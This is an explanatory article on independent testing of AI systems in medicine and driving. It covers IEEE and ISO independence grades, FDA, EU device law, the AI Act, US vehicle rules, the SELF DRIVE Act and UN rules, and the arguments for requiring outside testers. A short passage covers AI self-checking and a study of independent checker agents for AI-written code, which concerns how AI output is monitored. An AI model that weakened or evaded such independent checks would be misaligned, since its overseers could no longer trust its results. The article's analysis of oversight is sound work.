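# Independent human testing of AI systems in medicine and driving

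## What independent testing means

Independent testing of an AI system is testing designed and run by people who did not build the system, do not answer to its developer and do not gain from the result. Engineers developed many of the ideas behind it for spacecraft, submarines and cars. Those ideas now matter in medicine and driving, where AI systems read scans, predict which patients will get worse and drive cars with nobody at the wheel, and where a mistake can injure someone. Most of the evidence that these systems are safe comes from the companies that build them. People disagree about whether independent testing should be required before the systems are used.

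Take a hospital that wants earlier warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A company offers a tool that reads patients' records and raises an alarm when someone seems to be developing it. The sales material gives impressive accuracy figures, which the company measured itself, on patients it chose. The hospital buys the tool and switches it on. Nobody outside the company has checked the figures, and nobody at all has checked them on this hospital's patients. (Many American hospitals took up a sepsis tool from Epic, the health-records company, in roughly this way.)

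The hospital lacks both an outside tester and fresh data, which are easy to confuse. If the company measures its tool again at a new hospital, that is external validation, meaning a measurement on patients or places that played no part in building the system. It is still developer testing, because the company controls it. An outside expert who closely checks the company's test reports without running the tool is doing independent review. This can catch a lot, but the expert sees only the tests that the company decided to run.

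### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The usual reference for both is standard 1012 from IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The 2004 edition described verification as "building the software correctly" and validation as solving the right problem (IEEE, 2005), and the current edition keeps the distinction (IEEE, 2025).

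A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the sepsis tool's specification requires it to score every patient every 15 minutes and sound an alarm above a set score. If it does both reliably, it passes verification. But if most alarms sound after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the tool helps little, and only validation would reveal that.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, put the same point in symbols, borrowing from older work on software requirements. Let R be what the users need, S the specification, W the assumptions about the place where the system will run, and P the program. A correct system has to satisfy two conditions:

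P ⊨ S  and  S ∧ W ⊨ R

Here ⊨ means roughly "guarantees" and ∧ means "and". Tests against the specification can settle only whether P ⊨ S. The other condition can fail even if the program doesn't change. If the developer assumed that nurses enter vital signs within minutes, but nurses at the new hospital enter them at the end of a shift, W is false there and the alarms come late, which no amount of testing at the developer's own site would show.

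Medical researchers use "validation" more narrowly, usually to mean measuring a tool's accuracy on a set of patients. A tool can do well on that measurement and still fail validation in the engineers' sense.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE left open who should do either check, so it does not have to be an outsider. Its description of independence appears in an annex that is guidance, not a binding requirement. The annex is still the clearest account of what "independent" means, and it divides independence into three parts.

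Technical independence means that the testers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools where they can. If a separate tool would cost too much, as a large simulator might, and testers share the developer's simulator, they should test it first, because a fault in it could hide a fault in the product.

Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the testing. Its people choose what to test, how and when, and can report what they find without the developer's approval.

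Financial independence means that the developer does not control the testing budget. Otherwise, a developer that is running late may spend the testers' money on its own problems.

These kinds of independence are matters of degree, and IEEE graded five common arrangements on all three. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation does the checking and is fully independent in all three ways. IEEE noted that regulations and standards generally require this form for software whose failure can kill. When a developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not work on the product, IEEE rated all three kinds of independence as conditional. When the checkers work alongside the developers and attend the same reviews, it rated all three as minimal.

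Sources disagree about the "modified" form, in the middle of the scale, where one lead contractor manages both the building and the checking. IEEE rated it as fully independent financially because the checkers have their own budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the space shuttle's software, judged nearly the same arrangement more harshly because the checkers and the builders get their direction and funding from the same place. The harsher view seems right for commercial AI, because a separate budget protects the testers only as long as the person who approves it wants to hear bad news.

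US Air Force officials told the National Academies' committee that independent checkers had found errors that everyone else would have missed. But they also said that findings took longer to arrive when the checkers were further removed from the daily work.

NASA turned the guidance into a rule in *SWE-141*, an entry in its software handbook. The rule requires independent checking for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion, among others, and bars any checker that belongs to a company associated with the developer. If NASA cannot afford to check a qualifying project, the project must pay for the work itself or obtain a waiver.

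### How the car industry grades independence

Carmakers use a finer scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which comes from ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes the standard as an adaptation of IEC 61508, which covers such systems across industries. Engineers list the hazardous events that a fault could cause and give each one an ASIL rating. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that ASIL A marks the lowest risk and ASIL D the highest, and that the rating determines how much rigour the standard requires of the developer.

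Part of that rigour is independence, which ISO (2018) grades from I0 to I3:

- I0: the check is only a recommendation, but whoever does it must not be the author of the work.
- I1: the check is compulsory, and a different person must do it.
- I2: the checker must come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

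| Check | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the test strategy | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Overall safety assessment | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The required grade of independence mostly rises with the hazard. The hazard analysis is a sensible exception, because it produces the ASIL ratings and an error there would loosen every later check. It is odder that the review of the test strategy stops at I2, so a colleague from a neighbouring team can judge whether the planned tests are good enough even for the most dangerous functions.

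I3 requires a separate department, which can belong to the same company, although people sometimes describe the scale as running up to a different organisation. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018), which compares the car standard with one for aircraft electronics, likewise describes the checkers as coming from "a different department or organization". The parent standard goes one step further. Its scale runs from an independent person through an independent department to an independent organisation, according to the table in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide. But even there, according to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, a company may use its own unit as the "independent organisation" if that unit has separate management and resources.

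The grades also cover only reviews, audits and assessments, in which someone judges documents and processes. According to the avionics comparison, ISO 26262 calls for independence only in these checks. So a carmaker can comply fully even if its own engineers run every test and its own staff review the results. ISO is revising the standard, and the new first part of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was still a working draft in March 2026.

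### Where common arrangements fall

The ratings below apply IEEE's three kinds of independence to the most common testing arrangements in medicine and driving. They are rough judgements, and particular cases will differ.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Do outsiders run tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model checks its own output | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | No |
| A separate team in the same company | Partial | Partial | Partial | No |
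| A laboratory that the developer pays | High | Partial | Weak | Usually |
| A regulator reading the developer's file | High | High | High | No |
| A hospital's own trial | High | High | High, unless the seller funds it | Yes |
| A university study | High | High | Depends on the funder | Yes |

Self-testing is the least independent kind of testing, though it too comes in degrees. Sion and April adapted IEEE's scheme to AI agents that write software. A checking agent is technically independent if it cannot see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. It is managerially independent if the builder's process cannot start it, configure it or stop it. They replaced the financial criterion with one about incentives, which says that nobody may reward the checker for approving the work. They planted 46 faults in three software services, and a checker that started fresh caught more of them than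 the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another company brought no further gain. Web services differ greatly from hospital wards, but the result suggests that some independence is easy to add even when no human is involved.

The paid laboratory is the hardest to place. Lundteigen notes in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that third-party firms such as TÜV and Exida usually issue the certificates for that standard. These firms have their own staff and reputations to protect, but their customer is normally the manufacturer. In IEEE's classical form, the buyer of the system typically hires the checker. The same laboratory doing the same tests would therefore rank higher if the hospital paid for them.

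A regulator may be independent in every respect and still run no tests, in which case its work is independent review rather than independent testing. IEEE's advice on reused software describes a similar option, in which a buyer reviews the developer's test results. IEEE lists as one drawback that this is "not a totally independent analysis", since the developer's choice of tests limits what the reviewer can find.

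IEEE counted black-box testing as independent. The tester feeds in cases and examines only the outputs, roughly as a hospital does when it runs its own trial. This method misses faults that do not show in those outputs. University teams can often examine only the outputs too, and they may also need the seller's permission to obtain the product.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Test results are usually reported as sensitivity, specificity and AUC, no matter who runs the test. In an invented but not unusual example, a hospital tries its sepsis tool on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis.

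| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool correctly clears, here 882 out of 980, also 90%. Although both figures are high, 98 of the 116 alarms a nurse on the ward gets are false, or about five in six.

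The cause is the rarity of sepsis. Patients without it outnumber patients with it by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among the healthy swamps the few true cases. If p is the share of patients who have the condition, then

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If 2% of patients on a ward have sepsis, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will be right in 16% of its alarms. In an intensive care unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, the same tool with the same sensitivity and specificity will be right in 69%. A seller can therefore report accurate results from one ward that mislead a buyer on another.

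Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The tool in the table scores 90%, while one that never raised an alarm would score 98%.

Most tools give each patient a risk score, and the hospital picks the score at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but adds more false alarms. AUC does not depend on this threshold. Pairing each of the 20 patients who have sepsis with each of the 980 who do not gives 19,600 pairs, and AUC is the share of those pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is a fair way to compare two tools on the same patients, but a buyer cannot use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

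All these figures also depend on the tester's choices. The tester has to choose a reference standard for who had sepsis, such as a panel of doctors or a set of billing codes, and a different standard moves patients from one column of the table to the other. The tester also decides how many patients to include. If only 20 of them have sepsis and the system catches 18, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Managerial independence matters because a developer that controls these choices can make its product look better without falsifying anything.

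The same arithmetic applies to cars. Nobody is in the road ahead most of the time, so even a pedestrian detector with a low false-alarm rate can make a car brake repeatedly for no reason.

### Three positions on who should test

Current legal requirements vary by country and product, and there are three main positions on what they should be. Supporters of mandatory independent testing want to keep medical and driving AI out of use until outsiders have run their own tests on it. Supporters of developer testing backed by surveillance would let the company do the testing and rely on regulators to collect and act on reports of faults and injuries once the product is in use. Supporters of automated checking would give much of the work to software, including other AI models, because they think human testers cannot keep up.

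Medical devices already go through testing both before and after sale, as Aboy and Minssen describe in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. The sides therefore overlap, and much of their disagreement is about how much to rely on each stage and who should do the testing. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, encountered the same disagreement when it asked the public about AI in general. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) quotes campaign groups who want companies to prove that their products are harmless before release, and start-ups who fear that compulsory licensing would protect the large firms already in the market. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system, but left open a requirement for high-risk ones.

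## What the law requires before use

The law rarely requires outsiders to run their own tests on a medical or driving AI system before people use it. More often it requires only independent review, in which outsiders read the developer's test results, and for some products it requires neither. Three questions help compare the regimes: who runs the tests, who reads the results, and what can a company sell when no outsider does either?

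### FDA clearance and approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, apart from some decision-support software. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most class I devices, and some in class II, without sending the FDA any test results. To sell the rest, they need the FDA's permission, which they can get by one of three routes.

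Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company with software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, for example, finds a similar product already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that both have the same intended use. If the new product works differently, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. For software that reads images, the evidence is usually a test on stored scans that doctors have already labelled. FDA staff read the file, send back questions and aim to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to reply.

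The FDA can ask for a clinical study, but the 510(k) route does not require prospective testing, in which researchers enrol patients first and then follow what happens to them. A company can therefore get clearance for a product that no doctor has yet used on a patient. The FDA compares the product with a predicate, an earlier device that may itself have reached the market by resembling something older, so hospitals can overestimate the evidence behind an "FDA cleared" product.

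For some devices, an FDA-accredited private firm can do the initial review before the agency decides. That firm also works from the device maker's results. The radiology company Harrison.ai has petitioned the FDA to waive agency review for some products from companies that already hold a clearance.

The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The supporting evidence varies a lot. In early 2018 the FDA granted De Novo requests for two AI products. Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to possible strokes, relied on a retrospective study of 300 CT images. IDx's system, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, relied on a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. Once the FDA grants a request, competitors can use the product as a predicate and take the 510(k) route. The FDA also sets special controls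 for each new category, such as particular performance tests, so limited initial controls can affect many later products.

Premarket approval is the strictest route and covers class III, the highest-risk devices. Few AI products have needed it. The company must show that its product is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials. Hospital doctors typically carry out the trials, and the FDA can inspect their records, but the company designs the study and pays for it. This is still developer testing by the definitions used here, though outsiders do and check more of the work than they do for a 510(k) file.

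AI developers also want to keep changing their products after clearance. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to agree to such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release the planned updates without a new submission. For example, a sepsis tool's developer might promise to retrain it every year and to release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 85% on a fixed set of patients. This arrangement is sensible because companies would make fewer improvements if each one needed a new clearance. But the FDA reviews the test plan before any results exist, and nobody outside the company has to review the results before the update is released.

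### Decision-support software outside device law

Some medical software never goes to the FDA because Congress, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Under the first condition for this exemption, the software cannot analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Qualifying software works with other information, such as notes in a patient's record, and makes recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

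Congress in effect made the doctor the independent reviewer. A doctor who can see why the software suspects sepsis in one patient can judge that suggestion. But the doctor cannot tell how often the software misses sepsis, because in those cases it makes no suggestion to review. Only a test on many patients would show that, and this law does not require one.

How much software is exempt therefore depends on how the FDA interprets the conditions. Covington describes complaints that the agency's 2022 guidance added restrictions with no basis in the statute. One critic now chairs the Senate's health committee. The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. They also quote the FDA's commissioner as saying that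 the new guidance and a companion document would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither document mentions AI. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for patients and caregivers can still count as a device.

A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). For higher-risk software, the guidance had recommended a review of the clinical evidence by someone who had little part in the development and nothing to gain from the product. The guidance wasn't binding, so withdrawing it removed no legal duty, but it was one of the few places where the agency had described who should count as an independent reviewer.

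### European device law

In the European Union, most of the document review is done by notified bodies, which are certification organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, manufacturers can declare most class I devices compliant themselves. Medical AI seldom falls in class I, because the Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, where a notified body is required.

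The notified body audits the company's quality system and reads its technical documents, including a clinical evaluation that the company prepared. In classes IIa and IIb, it reads the documents for only a sample of devices. When it assesses the documents, the Regulation requires it to either carry out adequate physical or laboratory tests or ask the manufacturer to do so. Asking the manufacturer is cheaper and leaves the developer in control of the testing. Notified bodies have also failed badly as reviewers, most famously over a French company's breast implants, which contained industrial silicone.

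A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can use it without a notified body's review if it meets certain conditions. Companies can also still sell some older devices under certificates issued under earlier, weaker rules. The European Commission said this transition would end on December 31 of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. It blamed the delays partly on limited capacity at notified bodies.

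The Commission proposed a broad revision of device law in December 2025. It would tie the notified bodies' involvement more closely to a device's risk and allow more flexibility in how often they audit. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year. National governments mostly like the plan, but several are wary of the simplifications' combined effect, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June. Parliament was then aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, so the revision is some way from becoming law.

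Narrower rules on how notified bodies quote prices and meet deadlines will take effect sooner. They do not apply to contracts signed before February 25, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). None of this would make outside testing a general requirement.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. A company can show compliance mainly through internal control, where it checks its own system and signs a declaration, or through third-party assessment, where a notified body examines its quality system and technical documents. The original Act (European Union, 2024) assigns internal control to most of the stand-alone uses on its high-risk list, including the triage of emergency patients. A triage system that is not a medical device could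 therefore reach hospitals with no outside review under the Act.

AI in a medical device is high-risk only if device law already requires a third party to assess the product. The notified body then checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirmed this arrangement and extended it to products that also appear on the stand-alone list. A triage system that is a medical device would therefore go to a notified body whenever device law requires one.

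The amendment also clarifies that a high-risk label does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards, and the AI Act preserves that option. Medical device law does not allow it for devices in class IIa and above. In medicine, the device's risk class therefore largely determines whether the manufacturer can do the assessment itself or needs a third party.

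The Act also comes closer to independent testing than the FDA routes do. If a notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For medical devices, the 2026 amendment kept both this duty and the notified body's right to see training and test data when it needs them. But a notified body that trusts the provider's documents does not have to run the software.

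These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, just before many high-risk obligations were due to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). AI in medical devices must now comply by August 2, 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. Notified bodies that already assess devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

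A model lawfully on the market before the cut-off can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, provided its design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major updates, even though an update may be the way to fix a fault in an AI system.

How much AI law will apply to devices by then is also uncertain. By August 2, 2027, the Commission has to identify where device law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. MedTech Europe, an industry association, says Parliament had supported moving the AI requirements entirely into device law, but national governments succeeded in keeping devices under both laws. The pending revision of device law reopens the question, since the Commission's proposal would make the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices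 and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

### Self-certification of vehicles in the United States

Under American law, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then sell it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the design first, so there is no equivalent of FDA clearance. NHTSA does buy some vehicles and pay laboratories to test them against the standards. This testing is fully independent, but it happens after the vehicles go on sale and covers only what the standards cover.

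The standards deal with things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none yet covers how well an automated driving system must drive. A company can put such a system in a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, certify the car and sell it without any federal official having seen evidence of how well the system drives.

NHTSA reviews evidence in advance only when a vehicle does not meet one of the standards, often because it has no manual controls. The manufacturer then needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a July notice, describes two kinds of exemption.

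A general exemption allows commercial sale or use. The manufacturer must meet one of four legal grounds, for example that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments and decides whether an exemption would serve the public interest. It can attach conditions, and it now prefers to widen a company's permissions step by step as the system develops. The statute does not require testing by anyone other than the applicant.

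NHTSA can grant a special exemption for purposes such as research and demonstrations. The process is quicker, and the agency answers by letter. It granted these exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025, and in April 2025 it opened the scheme to vehicles built in the United States.

Under this system, whether anyone reviews the driving software depends on the rest of the vehicle. A van without windscreen wipers may need an exemption, while a van with wipers and a steering wheel may not, even if the same software drives both. NHTSA has proposed dropping its requirements on wipers, defrosters and gear displays for automated vehicles without manual controls, since nobody in them needs to look through the windscreen to drive. The change makes sense for the equipment, but fewer vehicles would need an exemption, so NHTSA would review fewer driving systems before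 sale unless it created another reason to review them.

In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which may lead to a federal standard. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links this work to mishaps on the road. By law, such a standard must be objective, and its test procedures must let manufacturers make sure that their own vehicles comply. It would therefore fit within self-certification. Manufacturers would still do the testing before sale, but NHTSA's laboratories would have a driving standard to test against afterwards, which they now lack.

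### The SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, the leading bill on automated cars in Congress, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without first developing a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the bill, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, it would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, the hazard analysis and the system's performance. It would also have to explain how the system detects pedestrians, follows traffic law and comes to a safe stop.

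The list is fairly demanding, but the manufacturer would run the tests and choose the acceptance criteria. The evidence has to support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would give the safety case to the government only on request. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected at a hearing that nothing in the bill required routine submission, Smart Cities Dive reported. His objection seems right. Writing a safety case may make engineers think harder, but if no outsider reads it, there is no independent review, let alone independent testing.

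The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. States would keep control of matters such as traffic law and vehicle registration.

H.R. 7390 has not become law. A House panel advanced the bill on February 10, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), and the bill tracker Congress Docket records the subcommittee vote as 12 to 11. It appears to have gone no further, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it at the committee stage. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

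A separate bill for commercial vehicles such as trucks has had more support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a five-year highway bill that would require the Department of Transportation to write a safety standard within two years. Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that an automated truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Despite the article's title, only a committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported in July that the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. House leaders on the committee responsible for car safety hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the same package, but Peters and colleagues reported in June that there was no bipartisan agreement on it.

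### The UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems. The forum put common technical requirements into two legal instruments because its members check vehicles in different ways. Countries that use self-certification, such as the United States, can draw on a global technical regulation. Countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a design before sale, can apply UN Regulation No. 185.

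According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer must test its system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that it drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report on its vehicles once they are in use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the approach.

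Under type approval, a manufacturer cannot sell a car until an authority is satisfied with it. The authority usually relies on a technical laboratory, which runs some tests itself or watches the manufacturer run them. Compared with the other regimes covered here, type approval makes it more likely that outsiders will try out the product before the public does. But a few days on a track can cover only a tiny share of the situations a car will meet, so most of the evidence has to come from the manufacturer's simulations and road trials.

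One authority's approval can also serve many countries, which spares manufacturers from repeating the process in each one. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence would cover those that only receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Drivers in the receiving countries depend on how carefully the foreign authority did its work.

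The United States voted for the global regulation. Under the treaty behind it, a country that votes in favour must consider adopting the regulation into its own law but does not have to adopt it. Until NHTSA issues a matching federal standard, American manufacturers have no duty to follow the UN requirements at home. If NHTSA issues one, they could certify their own compliance.

### Britain and California

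Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and lawfully with nobody monitoring it, and the Act uses careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act leaves much of the detail to later rules, including how much officials will rely on a company's own tests.

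California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The company does the testing and the state reads the application, which is more than federal law requires for an ordinary car with an automated driving system. It is unclear how much of this would survive the SELF DRIVE Act, since requiring a permit to drive on public roads is not quite the same as banning sales.

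### The regimes compared

The last column lists what a company can sell without any outsider running tests or reading the results beforehand.

| Regime | Who runs the tests | Who reads the results before sale or use | What can be sold with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device routes | Developer, sometimes with hospitals | FDA | Exempt low-risk devices, planned updates, qualifying decision-support software |
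| EU device law | Developer; the notified body may test | Notified body | Most class I devices |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | Developer; a dissatisfied notified body must test | Notified body | AI in devices that need no notified body |
| US vehicle law | Developer | NHTSA, only for an exemption | Automated vehicles that meet the existing standards |
| SELF DRIVE Act (not law) | Developer | Nobody, unless NHTSA asks | Any system with a completed safety case, if the vehicle needs no exemption |
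| UN rules with type approval | Developer, plus some tests by a laboratory | Approval authority | No driverless system that needs approval |
| UN rules with self-certification | Developer | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| Britain, once in force | Details still to come | Government | No self-driving vehicle for road use |
| California | Developer | State agencies | No driverless service on public roads |

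## The case for mandatory independent testing

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper that proposes combining expert judgement with automated scoring, argues that companies that build AI systems "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", for the same reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts or approve their own drugs.

The comparisons with drug trials and financial audits are weaker than they sound. Drug companies usually run or pay for their own trials, so the independent part is the regulator's review of the results. Auditors examine the books themselves, but the company they audit pays them.

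### Who holds the view, and how far they go

Few people ask for a law requiring outsiders to run their own tests before a system is used. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small-business truckers in the United States, probably comes closest. Its letter to Congress, *Opposition to H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), asks for "independent validation" and full transparency before driverless heavy trucks may use public roads. Consumer Reports (2026), which tests cars itself, wants any federal law on automated vehicles to include independent validation of their performance. Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, asked for mandatory standards and "required independent review", which might mean only that outsiders read the manufacturer's documents.

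The demands are weaker in medicine. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, said that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional" when millions of people ask an AI system whether they need emergency care. He was quoted in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), about an outside test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, and did not say there whether the law should require such tests. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* and wrote that consumer health AI "may warrant" premarket evaluation like that for medical devices. Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, would require the FDA to act against ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device. Device makers mostly run their own tests, so treating chatbots as devices would add outside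 review more than independent testing.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that lawmakers should require outside evaluation only for riskier uses. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a stake in whether it is required.

### Four arguments

The supporters' reasons come down to four arguments:

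1. A developer earns more if its product tests well. Whoever runs a test can raise the score through choices such as which patients to include. So developers' figures will tend to flatter their products, and people with nothing to gain should run the tests.
2. Engineers design a system for the situations they expect. They, or colleagues who think as they do, then choose the tests. So a situation that nobody imagined will be missing from both the design and the tests, and a tester with a different view is more likely to find it.
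3. Each vendor measures its product on different patients and against a different reference standard. Such figures cannot show a buyer which product is better. So someone other than the vendors has to test the products side by side.
4. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk that they never accepted, unless somebody acting for them has checked it. Pedestrians do not agree to share the road with driverless cars, and patients may not know that software reads their records. So somebody acting for them should test the system first.

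Critics of the SELF DRIVE Act mostly cite the developer's financial interest. Brooks compared the bill's safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". A truck driver quoted in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* objected that companies could argue "with their own evidence" that their system is safe enough.

OOIDA also cites the precedent of electronic logging devices, which American heavy trucks must carry to track their location and running time. Manufacturers certify these devices themselves, with no outside testing, and OOIDA cites reports that hackers could use them to steal data or disrupt whole fleets. Abbott (2026), in *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify*, writes that hardly a month passes without regulators removing another such device from authorised use. Self-certification failed here,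 but an outside laboratory might have passed the same devices, because the regulator had set only minimal security requirements. OOIDA also has an interest in the outcome, since driverless trucks would compete with its members.

Tests of ChatGPT Health give some support to the argument about builders' assumptions. OpenAI's own benchmark for health AI already covered emergency triage, yet Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool underrated the urgency of about half of the emergencies in their main test. It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly. Most of its misses came from a worsening asthma attack, where the danger lies in how the illness is developing, and a builder might overlook that sort of case. But the main test contained only two emergency scenarios, and OpenAI may have known about the weakness and released the tool anyway. A separate team inside the company might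 also have been free of the builders' assumptions, so this argument supports technical independence more than financial independence.

The need to compare products would justify independent testing even if every vendor were honest. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) points out that most evaluations of eye-screening software have tested one product on one set of images, which leaves health services unable to choose between products. Vendors could share a test set, but a neutral party would have to hold it to prevent vendors from training on it.

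People who write about driving emphasize consent most. Brooks refers to victims killed by "an experiment for which they did not volunteer", and Land Line reports OOIDA's complaint that driverless trucks use the roads as a "testing track". New human drivers also share the road with people who never agreed to it, but they first have to pass a test, usually with an examiner who did not teach them. However, if driverless cars would crash less than the drivers they replace, each month of testing also exposes pedestrians to a risk they did not choose. The argument from consent is therefore strongest while nobody knows whether driverless cars or human drivers are safer.

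### Why the testers should be people

An independent machine could satisfy all four arguments. The argument for human testers begins with the reference standard, because a score means nothing until somebody has decided the right answers. In the test of ChatGPT Health, three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was, using clinical guidelines and their own experience. The researchers accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency as reasonable in half of the cases, so even the answer key involved a good deal of judgement.

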